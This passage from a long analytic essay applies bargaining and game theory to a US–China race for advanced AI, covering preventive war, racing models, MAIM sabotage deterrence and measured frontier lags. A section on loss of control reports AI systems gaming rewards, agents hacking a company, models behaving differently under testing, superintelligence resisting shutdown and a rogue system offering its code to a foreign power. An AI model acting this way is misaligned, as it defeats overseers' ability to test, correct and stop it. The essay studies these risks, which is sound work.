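Suppose that an attack delays the rival by k years, during which the declining state keeps half the benefit, and that the rival then overtakes it as before. With d = 0.9, the attack is worth 5(1 − 0.9^k) − c. If c = 1 and the delay is two years, the attack is worth slightly less than zero, whereas waiting is worth up to 1. The delay has to last about five years for the attack to be worth more than waiting. In "Arms race", the American cyberattack sets China back by only a month, which on these figures would be worth about 0.04 before subtracting c.

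This makes full-scale war less attractive but repeated sabotage more attractive. If a covert operation cost 0.1 and delayed the rival by a year, the declining state could gain by repeating it every year, as long as the rival did not retaliate or learn to protect itself. That pattern would be closer to sustained polarisation than to acute conflict. Supporters of MAIM, deterrence by threatened sabotage, hope that the possibility of such attacks can be made into a stable balance.

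A short delay matters much more in a close race. An attacker three months behind could take the lead by delaying its rival six months, which would reverse the shift in power instead of postponing it. But the rival would then be the declining state, with the same motive to strike back.

### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the variables that shape pressure for preventive war and applied it to AGI. The bargaining model suggests that the variables that should matter include how far and how fast AGI would shift power, how much the states would lose by fighting, whether an attack could stop the rival or only delay it, and how sure leaders are about each of these.

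Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, even though the state that is behind appears to have more to fear.

The model offers a possible explanation. Suppose the leader has AGI and would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 50 per cent chance once its rival has AGI too. That makes the leader the declining state. Even if war costs it 5, fighting now is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most 1. In the bottom row of the table, the shift and the cost of war were just as large, but the result was peace because the declining state had only an even chance of winning. A state with a temporary monopoly has more to gain from a war and less time to fight it. These odds are invented, though, and "winning"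 may mean little against a rival that can still fire nuclear missiles.

The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI covered the RAND study under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and summarized it as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Import AI also described a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may make an attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared.

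Karl Mueller also emphasizes leaders' beliefs more than what the technology can actually do, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

The declining state's belief about whether power will shift matters most when it expects war to cost little. Suppose it thinks that either the large shift will happen or the two sides will stay evenly matched. If war costs 1, attacking is worthwhile once the state thinks the shift is more than about 17 per cent likely. If war costs 3, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent. If war costs 4 or more, attacking is not worthwhile even if the state is certain that the shift will happen.

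Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each claim an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. That is below the threshold for attack even when the cost of war is only 1.

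Chinese leaders may well have such doubts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But it also expects China to follow American progress closely, partly because American AI projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. This scepticism could fade within months if Chinese officials saw evidence against it.

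### The case for a significant risk

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. He thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition means nobody could punish it for breaking a promise. Other states would have to rely on its goodwill to stay independent, so they would have a strong reason to attack first. Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, although by the usual definition it would be preventive.

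Delaney stresses that other states could happily accept a rival's superintelligence if they were certain of their safety and of a share in its wealth. But no existing institution can give them that certainty. Patell and Guest explain why ordinary reassurance would be weak. A government that breaks its word today loses trade and allies, but these losses may look trivial next to the gains from total dominance. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had the advantage. Even a government that meant its promise might change its mind or be replaced by one that had not made the promise.

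This is a good argument that a deal based on promises would fail, but such a failure does not always lead to war. In the bottom row of the table, no promise is credible either, yet the declining state still prefers peace because it would lose more by fighting. To conclude that war would follow, Delaney must also assume that governments believe fighting is better than submission.

They might believe this if they expected submission to be bad enough. The model measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake, so the same physical destruction counts for less when a state is fighting for its survival than when it is fighting for an island. If the higher stakes lowered c from 5 to 2, war would be worth 3 and waiting only 1. Patell and Guest accept that a state facing a threat to its existence might think the risk of nuclear war worth taking. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*,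 point out that the assumptions behind a race are themselves dangerous. Anyone who urges the United States to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect China to believe this, which would give it a motive for war.

Readers of Delaney's essay disputed his other premise. One had investigated the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because nuclear retaliation is so hard to prevent. Another expected superintelligence to look from abroad like a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread slowly, as those of computers did. If so, rivals might never see a point where they had to choose between war and submission. The size of the shift is an empirical question, but the second objection would apply even if the shift were large, because it concerns what rivals can see.

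Patell and Guest place the RAND work at the low extreme of opinion on how likely preventive war is, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high extreme. The lower estimate seems better supported for now. An attack makes sense only if leaders expect a large and sudden shift in power, think they can stop it, and regard the consequences as bearable, and there are good reasons to doubt each of these conditions. But "low in absolute terms" is imprecise, and even a small chance of war between nuclear powers would matter a great deal.

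### When neither side knows who is ahead

The model of preventive war assumes that both sides agree on their chances of winning, but with AI they may not. Delaney notes that satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable its models are. The problem will get worse if companies keep their best models for internal use. Spies inside the rival's leading project would help, but a government could not be sure it had any in the right place.

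A government that is ahead also has reason to exaggerate its AI capabilities to frighten a rival into concessions, or to conceal them to avoid provoking an attack. If China said nothing about a new military model, American analysts could not tell whether the model was weak or China was hiding its strength.

In Fearon's $100 example, war costs each player $20. If both are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. Deals are also impossible whenever each player thinks its own chance of victory is above 70 per cent. But if war cost each player more than $50, some deal would remain even if both were sure of winning. The prospect of nuclear war could therefore prevent much mistaken confidence from leading to a deliberate war.

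It would not prevent every miscalculation. A state that does not know how much its rival will tolerate must either demand little or demand more and accept a higher risk of war. Powell notes that the best choice usually carries some risk of war. The American ultimatum in "Multipolar world" is a gamble of this kind.

Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their chances of victory because a rival refused to back down, even though the refusal could mean that the rival was stronger than it looked. Leaders did often revise their view of a rival's determination. He suggests that the complexity of war may explain more disagreements about strength than secret information does. AI would add to that complexity, since nobody has seen two large militaries fight using AI at this level.

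Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence on a rival's AI progress probably would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A leader who ordered strikes on data centres might not know whether they were being used to build superintelligence or a commercial product such as a shopping assistant. Doubt about who is ahead therefore makes a planned preventive attack harder to justify, even though it can make a crisis over another issue more dangerous.

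### Whether faster progress would help

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is the greater danger. She sees the period before AGI arrives as the risky time, because states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other, so she concludes that faster development could make the world safer. She compares it with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty.

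Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate parts of a crisis, such as how a rival would respond to a blockade or what sanctions would do to their own economy. If rivals used compatible methods and reached similar forecasts, they would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, computing power in use and other signs of progress, though not a system's full design. She admits that a state may lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own, and suggests small steps that each side can check, such as audits of hardware and energy use.

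Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety and security, and he expects the consequences to grow as governments adopt the technology for national security. If he is right, a faster race would also be more secretive, because a government that is cutting corners would be reluctant to let outsiders inspect its work.

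Bargaining theory raises another problem for Kreps. A faster race might shorten the period of doubt, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, and sudden shifts are the ones that make preventive war attractive. Clearer information does not help if it is alarming. Powell observes that Britain grew steadily more certain of Hitler's aims during the 1930s, and that this led it towards war because it learned that it could not accept them. If China knew for certain that the United States was a year from superintelligence, it would no longer have the doubts that might now hold it back from preventive war.

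Kreps's case is therefore strongest if AGI brings only a modest military advantage, because misunderstanding would then be the main remaining danger. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would give governments time to build the shared methods her proposal needs. Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On that much shorter timetable, governments would have to build those methods during the race.

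## Models of racing, restraint and threatened sabotage

Bargaining theory treats a shift in power as given and is used to analyze whether it will lead to war. In an AI race, governments cause the shift themselves by deciding how fast to build. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why two governments may both build fast when both would prefer to go slowly. It also helps assess MAIM, the proposal that rivals should restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

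### Why both sides race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and gains A, while the other gains B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of new weapons, uncontrolled AI or great-power conflict.

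The table gives one country's average payoff. The rival's payoffs mirror it.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The result then depends on the cost of acceleration.

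| What happens | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| The country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| The country holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to go slowly would fail because each side would gain by breaking it.

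When c is 30, a country loses by accelerating against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. But a mutual race is stable too, because a country that held back alone would get 10 instead of 30. This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. The game takes this form when c is above (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount a country gains by improving its chance of being first, which is 20 in this example.

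Given the payoffs in the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it believes the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than 20/c. That threshold is two-thirds when c is 30 and one-fifth when c is 100, so a country needs less confidence in its rival's restraint when a race looks more dangerous.

Even an enormous c does not rule out a race, though, because the model makes the questionable assumption that once one country accelerates, both face the full danger, and the other adds none by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions they would relax. If a second racer added more than 20 in further risk, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

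The gap between winning and losing matters just as much. If the loser got 80 instead of 20, being first would matter so little that restraint would be stable even with c at 10. A race is therefore hardest to stop when both governments expect the winner to take most of the benefits. Abraham and colleagues also note evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China may expect to lose little by coming second, and the two countries face different payoffs.

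### Gains along the way

Governments can change their minds during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again each round whether to race. With probability p, a round passes without AGI, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each earns 5 a round when both hold back and 4 when both race. If only one races, it earns 7 and the other earns 3. With p = 0.9, an average of nine such rounds pass before AGI arrives.

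If each country had to fix its pace at the start, these gains would not prevent a race. Joint restraint would be worth 60 + 9 × 5 = 105 to each, but a country that raced alone would get 70 + 9 × 7 = 133. Restraint would be stable only if safer research earned at least 1.1 more each round than racing alone. That would be hard to achieve, though it might happen if customers paid extra for reliable systems.

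Joint restraint becomes much easier if countries can retaliate. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races permanently. A country that breaks the truce has a 10 per cent chance of getting AGI in that round, with a payoff of 70. Otherwise it gets 7 once and then enters a mutual race worth 86. Its average payoff is 90.7, less than the 105 from keeping the truce. When AGI is a long way off, restraint mainly requires that each round of holding back together has a higher payoff than a round of racing together, here 5 against 4.

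The truce becomes fragile as AGI approaches. If p falls to 0.5, keeping the truce is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 65.5. The model holds p constant, but real governments might foresee this point. Knowing that the truce would end anyway, they would no longer be deterred by the threat of retaliation and might race from the start. Abraham and colleagues describe the same unravelling in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help to preserve the truce.

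A state must also notice that the other side has cheated before it can retaliate. In "Multipolar world", neither government can reliably detect cheating, so the truce lacks the main support the model would give it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that covers in more detail how competitors cut corners. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The paper calculates how much safety each team would give up, given what the others do.

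More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely. Both effects are strongest when the winner is decided more by risk-taking than by skill. With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. Enmity matters because the more a team minds a rival winning, the more reason it has to take risks.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other. Suppose two teams know they are equally skilled. Whichever takes slightly fewer precautions will win, so each keeps cutting them until hardly any are left. If neither team knows how it compares with the other, a small cut improves its chances only a little and may not be worth the added risk. The effect depends on how close the race is, because a team that knew it was far ahead could be careful and still win.

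This complicates Kreps's argument that openness about progress would make a race safer. It can be dangerous for rivals to learn that they are nearly level, but restraint in the RAND model depends on their learning whether a truce still holds. An inspector sent to check the truce might also reveal how close the race is.

A state's own companies also compete, and some developers are much less careful than others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if most developers judge a system too dangerous to build, one that disagrees can build it and expose everyone to the consequences.

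### The Manhattan Trap

According to Katzke and Futerman, a race to superintelligence makes sense only if we assume that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect the race to be disastrous.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid the war that a rival facing defeat might start, and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The leader might keep its project secret, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time for safety.

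The assumptions also imply a risk of losing control of the technology. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Slow improvement would give other states time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave researchers very little time to adapt their methods of control.

If control held, the people who had it would gain the same advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that a small group in a company or security agency could stage a coup much more easily, and that a secret, hurried project would leave little room for democratic oversight. An American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

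They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In one of their examples, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, but it would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent.

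The weakness in this argument is that the assumptions raise the value of winning as well as the dangers. Suppose that in the RAND model the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. With x still at 0.25, joint restraint is worth 50 to each country. A country that races while the other holds back has a 75 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing is therefore the better choice for that country unless the chance of catastrophe is above one in three.

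Katzke and Futerman decline to say how likely loss of control is, so they have not shown that the danger is that great. They do have a partial answer, because restraint in the RAND model is a slower race that one side still wins, whereas they have in mind an agreement that neither side builds superintelligence. Such an agreement would leave both states secure and make restraint more valuable. However, a state that cheated would also be more certain to beat a rival that had stopped trying to build it.

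### When nobody controls the winner

Rendall and colleagues compare three dangers of a race: falling behind a rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Governments know the first two from earlier arms races. The first seems to call for going faster, and the second for reassuring the other side. A government that considered only these two might settle for a comfortable lead, even though a lead gained by neglecting safety offers little protection against the third.

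The dangers also worsen each other. A state that is losing ground may hand more decisions about nuclear weapons to machines, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" launch system as a precedent. The state would then have less time to correct an error in a crisis and would rely on systems that an enemy might have learned to deceive.

AI could slip out of control without any malice. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks like what they want, but capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues say some systems already knowingly break rules to get it. They cite, among other evidence, investigations published in August 2026 into how OpenAI's AI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results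 may not carry over to real use. A superintelligence with almost any goal would also have reason to stop people switching it off.

If the winner of a race lost control in this way, no state would have won. Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Other governments therefore cannot count on the leading country to use its extra time well.

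A balance of power would not remove the danger either. If two rivals each ran a 10 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose it is 19 per cent. The risk also accumulates over time, so that an invented figure of 2 per cent a year gives about a one-in-three chance of a failure within 20 years. Hostility between the blocs might even help a rogue system. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system could send its code to a foreign government with a promise of world domination.

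People could also give up control gradually, without any AI system rebelling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes armies and companies that hand over one decision after another to AI systems because any that refused would lose to rivals that did not. Eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving the country defenceless. Two hostile blocs would have a strong incentive to keep handing over decisions.

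### The logic of MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues propose slowing the race through rivals' fear of each other. They base the idea on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. They would have reason to do so because a state that controlled a superintelligence would have them at its mercy, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone.

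Rivals could act at several levels, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder:

1. Espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or breaking into its staff's phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or shut down cooling and power.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
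5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a saboteur could pass off a lot of damage as bad luck.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stable standoff because sabotage is much cheaper than protection. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understood this would see no point in seeking dominance. In the RAND model's terms, the threat of sabotage removes the advantage of racing, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

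They believe this situation already exists and depends on a shared understanding rather than a treaty. But they do not intend it to last for decades. States would have an incentive to accept inspections during the standoff, because openness would make sabotage less likely.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a government values the present balance at 50, dominance at 100, and the outcome in which a rival wrecks its project at 40. It would try for dominance unless it thought sabotage had more than an 83 per cent chance of success. To succeed, the rival has to see the project, recognise that it has crossed a line, be able to damage it and act in time. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is only about 66 per cent.

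A 50 per cent chance of sabotage would deter the government if failure meant a war that left it with nothing. These figures are invented too, but they show why MAIM is hard to keep limited. Mild sabotage may not deter a determined government, and threats severe enough to deter it could lead to war.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on the line

Large AI projects are hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but finding one is easier than learning what it is doing. For this reason, Michael Mazarr, who wrote RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival could justify starting a war.

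Hendrycks and colleagues respond that a spy needs only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the workplace chat program Slack to get into most AI companies. They add that the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to allow inspections. They also suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that AI inspectors might eventually examine a site and report only whether it was keeping the rules, without revealing its secrets.

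These answers are reasonable, but the one about espionage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the strategy, which calls for companies to improve their security so that terrorists cannot steal dangerous models. MAIM therefore needs security that stops terrorists but not foreign intelligence services.

Even with good information, governments would have to agree on what justifies an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals should spell out the escalation ladder in advance and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. But they admit this is difficult, and they list defining thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

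Their paper suggests one possible line, which they call an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do all AI research without people. They think a state that started one at full speed would probably lose control of it. But companies might hand over research one task at a time, and two governments could easily disagree about when AI had taken over the last important task.

Like one of Delaney's readers, Mazarr thinks gradual progress could spare rivals a choice between war and submission. He accepts that leaders might disagree, and that a sudden breakthrough would weaken his argument. Under MAIM, slow progress makes it hard to say when a rival has advanced far enough to justify sabotage, while fast progress may leave no time to respond.

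### Reaching the target in time

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argue that the threat is not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would instead aim at one dangerous project, mostly with cyberattacks, and could threaten other valuable targets if that failed. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough.

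MAIM has a better chance of working now than it will have later, because sabotage is easier when AI development is concentrated. Today the largest models need enormous data centres, and Katzke and Futerman point out that strict security would concentrate a project even further and make it easier to destroy. But they also note that developers might learn to spread training across many sites, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

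Governments could also deliberately weaken the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI sites so that nobody can gain by attacking them. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to protect their sites in this way, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice, China might think it was preparing a bid for dominance.

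Mazarr's objection about timing is harder to answer. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could use it to block their attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest acting early, since a large data centre takes years to build and rivals could sabotage or threaten it throughout construction. But the evidence is weakest then, because a government would have to guess from a building site what would run there years later.

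### How the same threats could keep the peace or break it

If MAIM worked, it would probably produce the sustained polarisation that bargaining theory associates with repeated sabotage. Each government would occasionally sabotage the other's training runs and tolerate the same in return, and neither would gain dominance. Nuclear weapons would discourage both from escalating, because sabotaging a data centre leaves the victim's missiles intact.

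Such a world might still go to war by mistake. Suppose an important training run fails because of a software fault. The government running it knows that its rival has threatened sabotage and that good sabotage looks like an accident. It retaliates by shutting down one of the rival's power plants, and the rival, which did nothing, sees an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a well-understood escalation ladder would prevent such misreadings. But a government can use the ladder only to judge how serious an attack is, not whether one has happened or who was behind it.

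Sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent because a threat can deter a government only if the government knows about it, while covert sabotage works best when the victim suspects nothing. Secret attacks might delay a rival without persuading it to stop, and open attacks would put its leaders under pressure to respond.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because it depends on a willingness to act first. Mazarr observes that the Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by going first. A leader who was unsure whether an attack was coming could wait and still retaliate, whereas under MAIM a leader who waits may lose the chance to act. Mazarr and his colleagues therefore fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

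This objection applies mainly to the most severe attacks. Espionage and small acts of sabotage are believable and might go on for years without war, but they would probably only delay a determined rival. Physical attacks could do more lasting damage, but a nuclear-armed victim might respond with force. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, which would also make an attack easier to order.

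## Measurements: does an AI lead last, and does it become dominance?

The models of racing assume that the first state to build advanced AI gains power over the rest. For that to happen, one state must have a lead that lasts or grows, and must turn it into military or economic control.

### How large the lead is

Frontier lag is the time by which a follower's best model trails the leader's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates it with an index that combines results from many AI tests. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

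Estimates from 2026 are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then, in five fields, including mathematics and hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, which the news site The Decoder reported, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is a rough guide to China's. The latest figure, in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, dates from late 2026.

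| Source of the estimate | Models that trail | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Best Chinese models | About 6.5 months |

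In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November 2026 that China's lag could reach nine months, but nobody has yet measured a gap that large among the newest models.

The length of the lead also depends on how one measures it. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which also came out that April, scored 159.4. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that gap equals more than six months of progress.

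Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. But in Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, on only 12 of 35 tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). Government testers also found it well behind the best American systems at hacking, which probably matters more than website design in a contest between states. However, CAISI's estimate relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

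A much-quoted figure from Stanford University is even harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026. The percentage compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of the score means little. The 39-point difference implies people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are also too easy to show which of two strong models is better.

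All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best system for its own staff could be further ahead than any of them indicates.

The American advantage in compute is much larger. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, which would be 94 per cent of the two countries' combined total. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a ratio of five, or 83 per cent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity cannot make up for missing chips and memory.

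The United States has much more compute than China but leads by only about half a year, partly because many AI companies and other users share its chips. If Washington pooled them in one project, as it begins to do in the "Arms race" scenario, the lead might grow without any new chips. China could pool its chips too, but it has fewer.

### What a lag in months can hide

Suppose we measure capability by the length of the task an AI system can finish without help, and the leader's best system can finish a 16-hour task. If this length doubles every four months, a rival four months behind is one doubling behind and can finish an eight-hour task. If it doubles every month, the same rival is four doublings behind and can finish a one-hour task. The ratio of the leader's task length to the rival's is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

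| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 months |
| 2 months | 4 times | 2 months |
| 1 month | 16 times | 1 month |

The leader's advantage can therefore grow even while the lag stays constant. If AI research sped up fourfold, analysts could still report a four-month lag while the advantage rose from twofold to sixteenfold.

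Believers in runaway leads expect a small advantage to become permanent because, once AI systems do most of the research, whoever has the best systems will improve fastest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch Anthropic made to investors while raising money, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The lag has not grown as predicted, though "subsequent cycles" leaves some time for the forecast to come true.

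The measurements so far do not show a runaway lead. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Earlier models had improved by only 6 points a year. The acceleration looks like the result of a single change of method rather than of research that keeps speeding itself up.

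The gap in points has also held steady. In Epoch AI's data, the best American model led the best Chinese open-weight model by almost eight points in both December 2025 and late April 2026. But each score is uncertain by several points, so a modest change might not show up in the data. An ability that matters more, such as designing weapons, could also be growing much faster even if the index of test results follows a straight line.

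The evidence for acceleration is more about companies' internal research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that firms with more compute can run more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it judged the gains to be perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected that to change within a few years. If so, the lead could grow even if the ratio of compute between the two countries stayed the same. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has said the gap may already be widening.

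Experts read this evidence differently because they disagree about what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a camp that sees AI as a powerful but normal technology that spreads gradually, as electricity did. Another camp expects AI to become autonomous and far more capable than people. Steady progress in 2026 fits the first view, but it would also fit the period before an intelligence explosion.

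### Why followers keep up

Chinese companies stay close partly by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect such answers. China's embassy in Washington has said the accusations of copying are unfounded.

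Copying helps a follower a good deal, but not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Epoch AI looked at smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The largest scored 73 per cent on a mathematics test and the smallest 29 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for R1. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, by copying, a follower can reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the American lead would be about 13 months without copying and that copying removes roughly half of it. This estimate is only a rough guide, because nobody can observe a race without copying.

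Anthropic also attributes Chinese progress to talent, evasion of export controls and large-scale copying. The company has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, but Epoch AI, which has no such interest, reaches a broadly similar view.

Ideas spread even when outsiders have no access to the model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's. Knowing that something is possible encourages others to invest in trying it.

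Companies can also give their models away. Most leading Chinese firms publish their best models for anyone to download, which helps third countries more than it helps China catch up. American companies can study the published methods too. Sharing models is a commercial decision, and such decisions change quickly. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has backed away from them, and Alibaba shows signs of doing the same.

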